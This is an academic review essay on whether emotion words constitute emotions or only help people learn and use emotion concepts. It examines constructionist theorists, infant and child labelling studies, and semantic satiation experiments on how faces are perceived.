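The claim that emotion requires the word itself, meaning its sound or written form, is hard to believe. A woman who has "resentment" on the tip of her tongue still resents her brother while she tries to remember the word, and Lindquist doesn't say otherwise. Yet the glue hypothesis requires the sound, because a child learning the word "anger" is still assembling its meaning and can't yet use that meaning to link unlike episodes.

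The claim is more plausible if it is about the meanings of words, which semantic satiation makes briefly inaccessible. But what "anger" means to someone is more or less what she knows about anger, so the claim becomes that nobody has a specific emotion without an emotion concept. Basic emotion theorists would still reject that, but it is no longer a claim about language. A psychologist who thought that people could form emotion concepts without words could accept it.

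"Language" can also mean the general ability to speak and understand. On this version, creatures that never acquire a language never have specific emotions. That could be true simply because they never got the chance to learn the concepts. This explanation is about what causes people to have concepts, so it leaves open whether words are part of an adult's anger. It would also hold for a speaker whose language has no word for anger.

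The remaining candidate is "concept knowledge supported by language", the phrase that Lindquist and her colleagues use most carefully. Their central claim, that this knowledge helps constitute emotion, still stands. To extend it to words, they need the further premise that adults still rely on words to hold their emotion concepts together. If children need the words only while learning the concepts, the strong claim about words fails, but the claim about concepts is unaffected.

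Lindquist could reply that the substitutions are harmless because words and emotion concepts have become so closely connected in adults that asking about one without the other is artificial. She and her colleagues come close to saying this when they call the two systems entwined. But their own experiments rely on separating them. They describe semantic satiation as temporarily disconnecting the sound of a word from its meaning, which would be impossible if words and concepts were inseparable.

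All these texts support the view that emotion concepts are part of emotion instances and that words help people learn and use those concepts. On this view, concepts help constitute emotions, while words play a causal role. Lindquist clearly suspects that words are also part of what makes an emotion concept a single concept, which is a stronger claim, and she sometimes writes as if it were established.

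### Barrett

Barrett gives words a smaller part than Lindquist does in her strongest statements. In "Solving the Emotion Paradox" (2006), Barrett proposed that people experience an emotion when they categorise their affect, relying on embodied knowledge about emotion to do so. Lindquist cited the article in 2009 for the point that a person's language largely shapes which emotion concepts they have, which is a claim about where concepts come from.

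In "Language as Context for the Perception of Emotion" (2007), Barrett, Lindquist and Gendron proposed that emotion words, with the knowledge attached to them, are a context for seeing a face and narrow down what an ambiguous expression could mean. The term "context" fits either reading. We don't usually think of a thing's context as part of it, which suggests the causal reading, but constructionists also count the dark alley and the sound of footsteps among the ingredients of fear, and those are context too.

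Barrett's 2017 article on the theory of constructed emotion defines a concept, without mentioning words, as a collection of patterns of activity across the brain that predict what is about to happen to the senses, how best to respond, and what resources the body will need to do so. This definition allows for emotion concepts that have no name, and in *How Emotions Are Made*, a book for general readers from the same year, Barrett says that such concepts exist. She asks the reader to imagine reaching into a bag of potato chips and finding it empty. The reader is disappointed that there are no more, relieved not to be eating them, a little guilty about having finished the bag, and still hungry. English has no word for this feeling, but Barrett expects readers to have it as they read, because the brain can combine concepts it already has into a new one. In her view, a word makes a concept much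 more efficient to use and to pass on to other people.

So Barrett allows an emotion concept without a word of its own. The chips example doesn't show how far she would go beyond that, because her readers follow an English description to build the feeling out of "disappointment", "relief" and "guilt", which all have names. Someone who knew no emotion words would be a harder case. Gendron and Barrett call language particularly critical for emotion, and say that people build emotion concepts from early in life by "harnessing the power of language". This suggests that Barrett would expect such a person to have far fewer emotion concepts than the rest of us, though not necessarily none. Her most definite claim that words constitute anything is about categories, which exist because people agree on them.

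### Russell, Clore and Ortony, and Cunningham

In 2015 Lindquist and colleagues said that most constructionists give concept knowledge a role in emotion, but that the specific prediction about language was their own. In 2017 Lindquist attributed the view that language is necessary for emotion to psychological constructionists in general. Three other constructionist accounts show that the more careful 2015 version is right.

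James Russell, the psychologist who introduced the idea of core affect, treats an emotional episode as a bundle of events. In "Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion" (2003), these can include a change in affect, a judgement about what caused it, changes in the body, and an action such as running away. The episode counts as fear if it sufficiently resembles people's script for fear. Words such as "fear" name these scripts, which differ somewhat from one language to another. The bundle can also include what Russell calls emotional meta-experience, in which a person notices her own state and classifies it as fear. But someone who runs from a bear can be having an episode of fear without classifying herself as afraid. Russell still takes the influence of words seriously. With Lindquist and Barrett, he co-authored the first experiment to use semantic satiation to study the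 perception of emotion.

Gerald Clore and Andrew Ortony define emotions by the situations they are about. In the model they published with Allan Collins in 1988, fear is displeasure at the prospect of something undesirable, and English words for it include "worried", "scared" and "terrified". Another of the model's emotion types is displeasure when a feared event happens. English has no ordinary word for this, so they called it "fears-confirmed". They evidently did not think an emotion needs a name to exist. In "Psychological Construction in the OCC Model of Emotion" (2013), Clore and Ortony describe appraisals as psychological aspects of situations that distinguish one emotion from another, not as triggers of emotions. On their account, emotion words refer to mental states. But they also think that people have schemas for interpreting experience as one emotion or another, and that these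 schemas are found in stories, songs and conversation, so language may play a large part in spreading them.

William Cunningham distinguishes emotions by how affect changes over time. In "Emotional States from Affective Dynamics" (2013), he, Kristen Dunfield and Paul Stillman suggest that emotions arise at least partly from comparing how good or bad things are now with how they were and how they were expected to be. Cunningham and Tabitha Kirkland had already tested part of this idea in "Mapping Emotions through Time" (2012), where they gave people simple descriptions of such changes and asked which emotion each would cause. People matched anger to expecting a good outcome and getting a worse one, and sadness to expecting a bad outcome and getting an even worse one. Here the words are labels for patterns of affect, and the researchers use them as evidence about those patterns. There was also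 a sign that words might influence the emotions, since the emotions came out as more distinct when people had to pick a single category than when they could mix several. But that result could be about how people report emotions, and Cunningham's account doesn't require words to be part of them.

| Author | Target | Strength of the claim about words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindquist | Instance, mainly felt | Constitutive and necessary, though the listed ingredient is knowledge | 2009 commentary |
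| Lindquist and Gendron | Instance, as perceived in others; the reason given concerns the concept | Constitutive, in contrast to superficial | 2013 review |
| Lindquist and colleagues | Instance, felt and perceived | Constitutive for concept knowledge; words support or bind the knowledge | Longer 2015 paper |
| Lindquist, Satpute and Gendron | Instance, as perceived; felt only "perhaps" | Helps constitute; deterministic reading rejected | Shorter 2015 paper |
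| Lindquist | Instance, felt and perceived | Necessary ingredient, but not sufficient | 2017 review |
| Satpute and Lindquist | Instance | Causal or constitutive, with a tentative lean to constitutive | 2021 review |
| Frye and Lindquist | Concept, which then shapes instances | Causal, mainly through learning | Later chapter |
| Barrett | Concept | Causal: words shape which concepts people have, but a concept can lack a word | 2006 article; 2017 article and book |
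| Barrett, Lindquist and Gendron | Instance, as perceived | Causal or constitutive, depending on whether context counts as a part | 2007 article |
| Barrett | Category | Constitutive, through collective agreement | "Emotions Are Real" (2012) |
| Russell | Category; sometimes an instance | Words name scripts; classifying oneself is an optional part of an episode | 2003 article |
| Clore and Ortony | Instance | Communicative: words refer to states that appraisals distinguish | 1988 model; 2013 article |
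| Cunningham | Instance | Mostly communicative: words label patterns of affect over time | 2012 and 2013 articles |

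## Are words needed only to learn emotion concepts, or for as long as they are used?

If children need emotion words only while learning the concepts, the words are a scaffold. A pianist may similarly learn the notes on the lines of the treble clef from the sentence "Every Good Boy Does Fine", forget the sentence, and still read music.

Words could also be a support that helps people use a concept they already have. An adult without the word "anger" might still have the concept, but apply it more slowly and make more mistakes. Or the word might be a permanent part of the concept, as rhyme is part of a limerick. Only this last possibility is a version of the constitutive reading, because a scaffold and a support both affect a concept causally.

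| Role of the word | Infants who know no emotion words | Children who are learning the words | Adults who lose access to a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Lack the concept or have only the beginnings of it | The word helps most while the concept is new | Keep the concept intact |
| Support | May have a rough concept | The word helps at any age, especially with hard cases | Use the concept more slowly or less precisely, but other cues help |
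| Permanent part | Lack the concept | The concept arrives with the word | Fall back on pleasant and unpleasant, and other cues do not help |

Infants can't show whether words are needed only to learn emotion concepts or also to use them, because a baby without words might lack the concept of anger in either case. But a baby who had the concept without knowing any emotion words would show that the word wasn't necessary for learning or using it.

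### How a shared word groups unlike things

The experiments behind the glue hypothesis used toys and cartoons. By 9 months, according to Lindquist and colleagues, infants who hear two different words expect two different objects, and infants who hear one word twice expect two similar ones. Two different tones or emotional expressions don't lead them to expect different objects. In another experiment, 10-month-olds saw cartoon creatures that differed in features such as head and tail size. When the infants heard a single word for all the creatures, they treated them as one kind.

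The usual explanation is that hearing the same word for different objects prompts an infant to look for something they have in common. If she hears "vehicle" when she sees a toy car and again when she sees a toy plane, the repetition suggests that the two belong together. She then pays less attention to the wings and more to what the car and plane share, so a new vehicle seems familiar to her. Infants don't form such categories when they hear tones or speech played backwards. Words don't help either if the objects have no fairly obvious category in common.

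Adults also learn categories better with words. In one experiment that Lindquist and colleagues describe, people learned by trial and error which of two kinds of "alien" to approach. Some saw or heard a nonsense name for each kind. The names added no information, but people who were given them were later better at telling the two kinds apart. In another experiment, adults looked at photographs of chimpanzees baring their teeth or screaming. Only those who had learned nonsense words for the expressions later showed categorical perception of blends between the two.

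People could still form categories without words. Lindquist and colleagues also describe a computer simulation in which artificial agents learned to divide up a range of colours. Agents that learned alone formed categories good enough to tell colours apart, but no two agents had the same ones. When the agents named colours to each other and adjusted after each misunderstanding, they ended up with the same categories. Lindquist and colleagues infer that children might never learn their culture's emotion concepts without communication, though the agents in the simulation needed it only to make their categories match.

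### What infants see in a face

Researchers test whether babies group faces by expression by measuring how long they look at them. They show a baby faces with one expression until she loses interest. If she then looks only briefly at a new person with the old expression but longer at a new expression, she has presumably grouped the faces by expression. Using a related method, Kotsoni, de Haan and Johnson (2001) reported categorical perception in 7-month-olds who saw a series of faces running from happy to fearful. *Superordinate Categorization of Negative Facial Expressions in Infancy* (Ruba, Meltzoff and Repacholi, 2020) reviews studies in which infants of about the same age also grouped angry faces and distinguished them from sad, fearful and disgusted ones.

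If these infants have concepts of anger and fear, that would count against the constructionists' account of learning. Shablack and Lindquist, in *The role of language in emotional development*, accept that if people need language to perceive specific emotions, infants without language should not perceive them. They reply that most of the experiments pair a pleasant face with an unpleasant one, so a baby could tell the faces apart by noticing only that difference. This reply fits Kotsoni and colleagues' experiment well, because their series of faces ran from happy to fearful. In *Emotion concepts in children*, one of the online notes to *How Emotions Are Made*, Barrett adds that 7-month-olds who distinguish sadness from anger may be noticing how activated the face looks.

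That can't explain how a baby tells anger from fear, which are alike in both respects. Constructionists then say she is responding to a feature of the face, such as a furrowed brow, without understanding what it means. Some evidence supports this. In a 1985 experiment, infants aged 4 to 7 months who had got used to closed-mouth smiles looked longer when a new person smiled with her teeth showing, as if this were a different expression. But other studies have found that infants group small smiles with broad ones, and reliance on single features seems to decline over the first year.

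Posed photographs make the reply hard to refute, because nearly every posed angry face has the same furrowed brow. They also make the infants' success less impressive, because the infants never have to group a scowl with a cold silence or an angry smile, which is the kind of grouping constructionists think requires words.

Constructionists do expect infants to have a broad category of unpleasant faces, and Ruba and colleagues tested whether they have one. They showed 96 infants, half of them 14 months old and half 18 months, photographs of three women who looked sad in some pictures and either angry or disgusted in others. Once the infants had lost interest, they saw four pictures: one from the series, a new woman with one of the same expressions, a familiar woman with a new negative expression, and a familiar woman smiling. Infants with a category of unpleasant faces should have regained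 interest only at the smile. The infants looked at the old picture for 7 seconds on average, at each of the two new negative pictures for about 13, and at the smile for 16. The longer look at the smile shows that they were sensitive to pleasantness, but they had not grouped the negative faces into one category.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 128 other infants, who heard a woman say "toma" twice after each expression appeared. The word made no difference to infants who had seen angry and sad faces. But those who had seen disgusted and sad faces now looked at each of the three negative pictures for 11 or 12 seconds and at the smile for 18. They had apparently formed a category that included anger, an expression they had not seen before the test. The difference from the first experiment was not statistically significant, so Ruba and colleagues tried again with 48 infants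 aged 14 months and faces that showed no teeth. The infants again grouped the negative faces only when they heard "toma", and this time the difference was significant.

Here a meaningless word helped infants group different facial expressions together, much as the glue hypothesis predicts. However, the infants heard either a word or nothing, so another sound might also have worked. The result also counts against part of Barrett's theory. She expects infants to start with broad categories, such as unpleasant faces, which words then help them divide into anger, sadness and disgust. These infants lacked the broad category until a word helped them form it. Ruba and colleagues point out that preschool children do seem to move from broad categories to narrow ones. They suggest that the difference may come from the tasks, since sorting and naming faces draws more on what a child knows than looking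 at them does.

In a later study, Ruba, Meltzoff and Repacholi showed infants pictures of one person looking angry in some and disgusted in others. The 10-month-olds grouped the pictures by person, while the 14-month-olds formed a category that included the same person's other negative expressions. When 10-month-olds heard "toma" with each picture, they grouped the pictures much as the 14-month-olds did without it. This suggests that a word can lead infants to form a category a few months earlier than they would have without the experimenter's help.

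Ruba and Repacholi make a similar point in *Beyond Language in Infant Emotion Concept Development*. They accept that children may learn some emotion concepts from labels, but argue that infants can also learn them without labels by picking up patterns in what they see and hear, as children do with written numbers. They were replying in part to Shablack, Stein and Lindquist (2020), who argued that language may help infants form emotion concepts before they can say the words. That is plausible, because children understand words before they speak them. In the first "toma" experiment, parents reported that 12 of the 128 infants said "happy", 6 said "sad" and none said "angry" or "disgusted", but this doesn't show how many understood those words. Shablack, Stein and Lindquist's proposal also makes the constructionist hypothesis harder to test, since a hearing infant who can't yet speak has still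 heard months of talk about feelings.

### Toddlers, boxes and labels

From about the age of 2, children can do a sorting task by the psychologists Sherri Widen and James Russell. They put photographs into a box if the people shown feel the same as the person pictured on it. When the box shows an angry face, 2-year-olds put in angry, sad, disgusted and fearful faces and leave out the happy ones. At 3 and 4, as they acquire the concepts of sadness and fear, they start to leave out sad and fearful faces too. By 7, children sort most faces as adults do, but not disgusted ones.

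Children's emotion vocabulary develops in a similar way. *Let's Talk About Emotions* reports that when Widen and Russell asked children aged 2 to 5 to name emotions in faces and stories, "happy", "angry" and "sad" came first, and "fear", "surprise" and "disgust" came later. The children applied the early words too broadly. These findings are correlational. A child may sort emotions more finely because she has learned "scared", or she may learn "scared" because she has begun to notice fear, and both sorting and word learning become easier as she gets older.

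Russell and Widen also varied how they marked the box. Children aged 2 and 3 sorted faces more accurately into a box for "angry" people than into one with an angry face on it, and the word's advantage grew over early childhood. In *Children's understanding of emotional facial expressions and verbal labels* (1985), children from preschool to second grade heard twelve stories about emotional events and chose the main character's feeling from pictures or words. They did well with both, but again did better with words.

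Barrett and Kensinger (2010) cite the box experiment as evidence that words add something a face alone doesn't provide. The experiment does show that a word can help a child while she is using a concept. If she had already fully learned the concept, this help couldn't be explained by words serving only as a scaffold for learning. But the word may have helped because it made the instructions clearer. A picture of an angry woman also shows a particular nose and haircut, so the child has to work out which features matter. With the word "angry", she doesn't have to.

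Price, Ogren and Sandhofer (2022), in *Sorting Out Emotions*, asked 128 children aged 2 and 3 to sort photographs into groups marked with emoji faces. All the children sorted the same pictures, and the only difference was whether the experimenter used an emotion word ("happy faces go here") or said "these kinds of faces" instead. Half the children heard each version. The emotion words had no significant effect on how children sorted happy, sad and angry faces, which children learn first, but those who heard the words were better at sorting surprised, disgusted and frightened faces.

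This is what we would expect if words were a scaffold, useful while children learn an emotion concept and unnecessary afterwards. But a 3-year-old who sees a smiling emoji may think "happy" without hearing it, and so still be using the word. Each set of emotions was also tested on a separate group of 64 children, and a significant result in only one group doesn't prove that the words helped that group more.

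Children's learning from stories suggests that the word has to mean something to them already. In *Emotion Words May Connect Complex Emotional Events and Facial Expressions*, Ogren and Sandhofer tested how well 54 three-year-olds matched faces to stories about people who were annoyed, disgusted or nervous. Between two tests, some children heard the specific emotion word with each story, some heard a vague description and others heard something irrelevant. Average scores rose by 1.00 point with the specific word and by 0.11 with the vague description, but fell by 0.28 with the irrelevant information. Children were randomly assigned to the groups, so this is evidence that the words caused the improvement.

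*How Do Emotion Words Impact Children's Emotion Learning?* (2024) tested invented words as well as real ones. Each of 72 three-year-olds heard either "she feels annoyed", "she feels wuggy" or "she sits down" with a story and a face. Only the children who heard real emotion words improved, which suggests that a new sound is not enough to link a story to a face. "Annoyed" probably helped because the children had heard it before and could use what they already knew about it.

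"Toma" did help infants, but they only had to group faces, and they heard the word repeatedly with varied examples. Linking a kind of face to a kind of event is harder, and a few hearings may not have been enough for "wuggy" to help. The two results could therefore reflect two effects of words, neither of which requires the word to be part of the concept. A new word can start a category, and a familiar one can call up knowledge a child already has.

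### Vocabulary and emotion in daily life

Most of these experiments use posed faces. To study children's own emotions, Nencheva, Nook and colleagues (2024) relied on parents' reports in *The Emergence of Organized Emotion Dynamics in Childhood*. Across five studies with about 900 children, mostly under 5, the researchers found that older children stayed in one emotion for longer and moved more often between two pleasant or two unpleasant emotions, such as from sadness to frustration. In two of the studies, with 239 and 99 children, parents also reported which words their child could say. Parents in the smaller study recorded their child's emotions about six times a day for ten days.

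In both studies, children with larger vocabularies had better organised emotions in this sense. But vocabulary increases with age, and after the researchers took age into account, the link held only in the larger study. Children also moved in a more organised way from emotions they could name, but after accounting for age, this result held only in the smaller study. Frye and Lindquist cite the link for named emotions as important evidence, while granting that it is correlational. They don't mention that it disappeared in the larger study.

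The same parents supplied both sets of data, and a parent may notice more in a child who can say what she feels. Another drawback is that moving from sadness to frustration rather than joy shows that a child's feelings are organised by pleasantness, which on the constructionist account needs no words. Even a strong link with vocabulary would therefore show little about whether the word "anger" helps a child to be angry rather than just upset.

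A similar problem affects research on older children and young adults. In 2017 Erik Nook and colleagues asked people aged 6 to 25 to judge how similar emotions are. Younger children relied mainly on pleasantness, while older participants also considered how activated an emotion is. Of the explanations the researchers tested, only verbal knowledge statistically accounted for this change with age. That is better evidence than a simple link between age and vocabulary because it makes general reasoning ability a less likely explanation. But the researchers tested each person at only one age, so they couldn't see whether a person's vocabulary grew before their judgments changed. The change also concerned how people used pleasantness and activation, not how they told anger from fear. In later work by Nook and colleagues, people's definitions of emotion words grew more abstract until about age 18,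 which shows that emotion concepts keep developing after children know the words, at least as far as people can express them.

Children who get less language, or get it later, could provide a stronger test. Lindquist and colleagues cite a study in which children with language impairments divided their feelings only into broad kinds such as "good" and "bad". But a child who has trouble with words will describe her feelings crudely even if she feels anger and fear as distinctly as anyone else. Many deaf children born to hearing parents also have little access to any language in their early years. Sidera, Amadó and Martínez (2017) compared deaf and hearing children aged 3 to 8. The deaf children were behind in recognising fear, surprise and disgust in faces, but not happiness, sadness or anger. Those with better language skills did better, even after allowing for age.

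These are the same two sets of emotions that Price and colleagues used, and in both studies language mattered more for the set that children learn later. However, the deaf children's results are correlational. A child who can't follow the conversation at dinner misses the word "disgusted" and also the story about the spoiled milk. Conversation teaches children what causes emotions and what people do about them, so missing it could hold a child back even if the words themselves contributed nothing.

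### Why learning does not settle constitution

Suppose experiments proved that no child can acquire a concept of anger without a word for it. Hoemann and colleagues think a child can experience an emotion only once her brain can put together the concept, so on their theory, a child without the word would never have been angry. The experiments would support that conclusion only if the theory is right about what anger is. D'Arms and Samuels, two philosophers, object that the theory confuses the ability to have emotions with the ability to think about them. People can be wrong about their own emotions, as when a man sincerely denies being jealous while he searches his wife's coat. Similarly, a 2-year-old who puts frightened faces in the box for angry ones may still feel ordinary fear of the neighbour's dog.

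Constructionists can reply that a person may use a concept without knowing it, so the jealous man could be interpreting his feelings as jealousy while denying it to himself. That would defend the claim about concepts but not the claim about words. He could have learned the concept through the word without the word being part of his jealousy now, just as the pianist no longer uses the sentence that taught her to read music.

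Experiments in which a word immediately helps a child suggest that words do more than help children learn emotion concepts. But to test whether a concept continues to depend on its word, researchers would have to take the word away from someone who already has the concept and see whether the concept survives. Ruba, Price, Ogren and their colleagues all gave words to some children and withheld them from others instead. Shablack and Lindquist acknowledge that the causal evidence they rely on comes from adults.

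## Does losing hold of an emotion word change how a face is seen?

Psychologists can use semantic satiation to make an adult briefly lose hold of the word "anger", though they can't make her unlearn it. Researchers at Vassar College described the effect in 1907. After people repeat a category name such as "royalty" about 30 times, they are slower to judge whether words from that category are related. The effect extends to pictures. Lewis and Ellis found in 2000 that people who had just said a celebrity's name 30 times took longer to decide whether a photograph showed that celebrity.

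If seeing anger in a face depends on the word "anger", satiating the word should make the anger harder to see. In the usual experiment, a word flashes on a screen either 3 times (about 2 seconds) or 30 times (21 seconds), and the participant says it aloud each time. Saying a word a few times primes it, making its meaning come to mind more easily than usual, so three repetitions are not a neutral comparison. A difference between the two conditions could therefore arise because priming helps, satiation hinders, or both.

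### Three experiments with satiated words

*Language and the Perception of Emotion* (Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues, 2006) reported the first experiments of this kind on emotion, three studies with American students. In the first study, 53 students repeated one of six emotion words either three or 30 times and then saw a photograph of a posed face. They pressed one key if the face matched the word and another if it didn't. When the face matched, they took an average of 1,362 milliseconds to respond after 30 repetitions and 1,306 after three, a significant difference. They were right 94% of the time in both conditions.

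When the face didn't match the word, participants took 1,367 milliseconds after 30 repetitions and 1,334 after three, which was not a significant difference. The slowdown was 33 milliseconds for these faces and 56 for faces that matched the word. Only a test of the interaction between repetition and word relevance can show whether 30 repetitions slow people more when the word fits the face. In Study 1 this interaction was far from significant (p = 0.50), so the results don't show that satiating "fear" slows people down more on fearful faces than on angry ones.

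That is a serious gap, because repeating a word 30 times not only satiates it but also takes ten times as long as repeating it three times, and may leave people tired or distracted. Every word in the experiment was an emotion word, so comparing relevant words with irrelevant ones was the only way to tell a loss of meaning from a general slowdown. Lindquist and colleagues suggested that satiation could itself cause a general slowdown. If related words are linked in memory, satiating "fear" might also weaken "anger" and slow people's responses to every emotional face. But fatigue would have the same effect. The researchers argued against fatigue because irrelevant words had not slowed people significantly, but that result is hard to reconcile with the idea that satiation spreads from one emotion word to the others. They also recommended that future experiments include an unrelated word, such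 as "car".

In Study 1, participants had to compare the face with the word they had satiated. They might have seen the anger as quickly as ever and then struggled to remember what "anger" meant. Study 2 avoided this by asking 40 students to judge whether two different people's faces showed the same emotion, which doesn't require naming it. When both faces showed the emotion they had been repeating, students took 953 milliseconds after 30 repetitions and 918 after three. The interaction was again not significant (p = 0.46). The comparison was also flawed because students never repeated an irrelevant word before seeing two matching faces, so any contrast between relevant and irrelevant words was partly a contrast between matching and mismatching faces.

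Study 3 added the missing trials and gave 37 students only 854 milliseconds to answer, so that difficulty would produce errors instead of delays. When the two faces matched each other and the repeated word, accuracy was 41% after three repetitions and 36% after 30, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.10). But the interaction was significant this time (p = 0.02). Averaged over matching and mismatching faces, accuracy fell by about seven percentage points after relevant words and hardly at all after irrelevant ones. This is the best evidence in the three studies that the meaning of the repeated word mattered. However, Lindquist and colleagues had expected the clearest effect when both faces fitted the word, and accuracy fell most, from 31% to 23%, when only one did.

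Accuracy fell from 41% to 36%. Both scores are below the roughly 50% that guessing would give on a task with two possible answers, because late answers counted as errors. The drop may therefore mean that people more often saw the wrong emotion, or only that they more often missed the deadline.

Lindquist and colleagues said their findings support a weak version of linguistic relativity, in which language shapes how people perceive a reality that already exists. They treated the stronger idea, that language creates the emotional reality people experience, as a hypothesis for later research.

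### Priming a face with itself

Even in a task without words, people might see a face normally and then silently label it before answering. In *Emotion Words Shape Emotion Percepts* (2012), Gendron, Lindquist and colleagues tried to find out whether satiation affects the percept itself, the visual representation the brain forms of a face.

The test relied on repetition priming. People respond faster to a picture when they have just seen it, provided the brain represents it the same way both times. Suppose a participant satiates "anger", glimpses a scowling face, and sees the same photograph again once the word has recovered. If the word plays no part in how she sees the face, the two percepts should match, and the first should speed her response to the second. If the word does play a part, the percepts should differ and she should lose some of this benefit.

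In Study 1, 60 students repeated an emotion word 3 or 30 times and saw a face showing that emotion for a twentieth of a second. They then saw a weak and a strong version of the expression side by side and chose the one they had just seen. They chose more slowly after 30 repetitions. However, the study had the same weakness as those of 2006, because it varied only the number of repetitions and used no unrelated words. Gendron and colleagues accepted that satiation might have affected how participants remembered the face rather than how they first saw it.

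Study 2 was much better designed. Its 48 students repeated a word 30 times before the faces appeared on every trial, so fatigue and waiting time were the same throughout. On some trials the word was the relevant emotion word, and on others it was an unrelated abstract word such as "future". The students then saw one face for a quarter of a second, followed by another, and judged whether the second person's eyes were close together or far apart. The question was unrelated to emotion, and the students never had to recall the first face.

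After the unrelated word, students responded 119 milliseconds faster when they saw the same photograph twice than when they saw two different people with different expressions. After the satiated emotion word, they were only 40 milliseconds faster, which was not significantly different from zero. The interaction between the word and the type of repeated face was significant (p = 0.007). Repeating only the person or only the emotion did not reliably speed up responses, which suggests that the benefit came from the image and not from its meaning or from a repeated response.

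The unrelated word therefore removes the simplest objection to the 2006 experiments, but another condition in Study 2 complicates the result. On some trials, the students said an unrelated word 27 times and then the emotion word three times, which should have made the emotion word especially easy to access. If priming depends on having the word available, it should have persisted, but it fell to 51 milliseconds and was no longer significant. Gendron and colleagues suggest that the unexpected change of word slowed people down in general. Yet when only the person or only the emotion was repeated, the students were no slower in this condition than after the unrelated word alone, and their average times were slightly faster. Perhaps saying any relevant emotion word just before seeing a face disturbs the priming, whether or not the word has lost its meaning.

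The two sets of experiments also seem to rely on conflicting assumptions about timing. Gendron and colleagues assume that satiation has largely worn off when the second face appears, by their estimate 600 to 800 milliseconds after the last repetition. In the 2006 studies, the faces appeared 700 milliseconds after the last repetition, and the argument depends on satiation still being in effect. Both assumptions could be true if satiation fades gradually, so that the word's meaning is less available for the first face than for the second. Neither set of experiments measured how much of the meaning was available at each moment.

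### Thirty crosses on a screen

The most thorough challenge to this research is a doctoral thesis, *The role played by language in the interpretation of emotional facial expressions* (Portch, 2016). Portch first repeated Study 3 from 2006 with 48 students in Leeds. They too did worse after 30 repetitions of a word than after three. As in 2006, the drop was clearer after relevant emotion words than after irrelevant ones, but the interaction was not significant (p = 0.09).

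Portch also separated wrong answers from late ones and found that late answers accounted for most of the drop in performance. The students missed the deadline on 19% of trials after three repetitions and 23% after 30, but their accuracy when they answered in time did not fall significantly.

She then changed what people did before they saw the faces. In two experiments they repeated either emotion words or the neutral words "pen", "desk" and "phone", first in random order and then in separate blocks. In another they repeated neutral words or invented ones, such as "gup" and "borbi", which have no meaning to lose. Finally, 38 people said nothing and instead tapped a foot or watched a cross appear on the screen, in each case 3 or 30 times.

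| What people did before judging the faces | Correct after 3 | Correct after 30 | Too late after 3 | Too late after 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said emotion words (repeat of the 2006 study) | 49% | 46% | 19% | 23% |
| Said emotion words, mixed with neutral words | 51% | 46% | 18% | 24% |
| Said neutral words, mixed with emotion words | 46% | 45% | 18% | 22% |
| Said emotion words, in a separate block | 47% | 44% | 32% | 35% |
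| Said neutral words, in a separate block | 43% | 42% | 32% | 35% |
| Said neutral words, mixed with invented words | 50% | 47% | 14% | 19% |
| Said invented words, mixed with neutral words | 50% | 47% | 16% | 19% |
| Tapped a foot | 50% | 46% | 13% | 19% |
| Watched a cross | 46% | 44% | 23% | 26% |

People missed more deadlines after 30 repetitions whatever they had been doing. Watching a cross 30 times doesn't satiate a word and is hardly tiring, so Portch doubts that fatigue explains the pattern. She thinks people lose track of when the faces will appear. They quickly learn that faces often follow the third repetition, and she noticed that on longer trials they tended to pause slightly before the fourth. After that they can't easily predict the thirtieth, so they are less prepared for the faces.

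This explanation could account for much of what Lindquist and colleagues found in 2006, and for Study 1 of the 2012 paper. It can't account for Study 2 of that paper, where people always said a word 30 times and only the word differed.

Portch's results leave open the possibility that satiating an emotion word has an effect of its own. When she mixed emotion words with neutral ones, 30 repetitions significantly reduced accuracy after emotion words but not after neutral words. The interaction was not significant (p = 0.17), so she could not conclude that emotion words reduced accuracy more, but an experiment with 48 people could easily miss a small extra effect of meaning. When she put the two kinds of word in separate blocks, the drop in accuracy was not significant for either.

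When Portch mixed emotion words with neutral ones, she also found that people judged two matching faces more accurately if they had just said the emotion both faces showed. After three repetitions they were right 58% of the time, against 47% after a neutral word. After 30 they were still right 57% of the time, against 50%. They seem to have kept using "sad" to help them judge two sad faces, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that 30 repetitions empty a word of its meaning. Portch suggests that they compared the word with each face before comparing the faces with each other. Some of them may also have been more inclined to answer "match" after a word that fitted a face.

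### What does repetition take away?

In 2010, Xing Tian and David Huber tested three explanations of semantic satiation. Repeating a word might weaken the brain's representation of the word itself, its representation of the meaning, or the connection between the two.

People completed a series of trials in which a cue word came before a target word. When the cue was the same category name each time, as in "fruit" followed by "apple", they gradually became slower to decide whether the target belonged to the category. They did not slow down in this way when the cues were different members of one category, such as "pear" and then "plum", which brought back the idea of fruit without repeating a word. This suggested that the meaning had not worn out. They also did not slow down when a word was repeated but they only had to decide whether the cue and target were the same word, so the word had not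 worn out either. The remaining explanation was that repetition had weakened the connection between the word and its meaning.

If Tian and Huber are right, a student who has said "anger" 30 times still has her concept of anger, and a scowl could activate it without the word. That would make satiation a better test of the claim about words than if it temporarily removed the whole concept, because any real effect on how she sees the scowl would suggest that people use the route from the word to its meaning when they look at faces. But it would also mean that these experiments can't show what happens to someone who has no emotion concept.

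Some evidence from brain recordings suggests that satiation affects meaning and not only speech. When people read a word that doesn't fit its context, the brain normally produces an electrical response about 400 milliseconds later, known as the N400. Gendron and colleagues cite a study in which a satiated word no longer produced it. Xu and colleagues (2023) satiated emotion words and recorded the brain's electrical response to faces. Such recordings can show how soon after a face appears its processing starts to differ, and a difference within the first 200 milliseconds would be hard to attribute to slow, deliberate labelling. These experiments still need a control like Portch's crosses, because a viewer who isn't expecting a face may also respond to it differently from the start.

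### Supplying the word instead

Other experiments test whether giving people an emotion word improves their perception of faces. *A New Look at Emotion Perception* (Nook, Lindquist and Zaki, 2015) found that people were faster and more sensitive when they matched an emotional face to a word than when they matched it to another face. People with alexithymia, who have trouble naming their own feelings, had difficulty matching two faces but not matching a face to a word. In a second study, the words shifted people's memory of a face towards the emotion named.

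This fits a wider pattern that Gendron and colleagues describe. People do well when they choose an emotion word for a posed face from a short list, worse when they have to come up with a word themselves, and worst when they have to match faces without any words. These differences partly reflect how hard the tasks are. A list rules out most answers in advance, and a word spares people from working out which features of a second face matter, as in the children's box-sorting task.

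Words might help simply because they provide context, as a funeral or a birthday cake would. Doyle, Gendron and Lindquist tested this in *Language Is a Unique Context for Emotion Perception* (2021) by comparing emotion words with pictures of emotional scenes, and found that the words had more influence on how people perceived faces. This suggests words are an especially effective cue, but an effective cue isn't necessarily part of the perception. A word may work better than a picture just because it is less ambiguous. "Sad" is more specific than a photograph of a graveyard, which could suggest grief, fear or peace.

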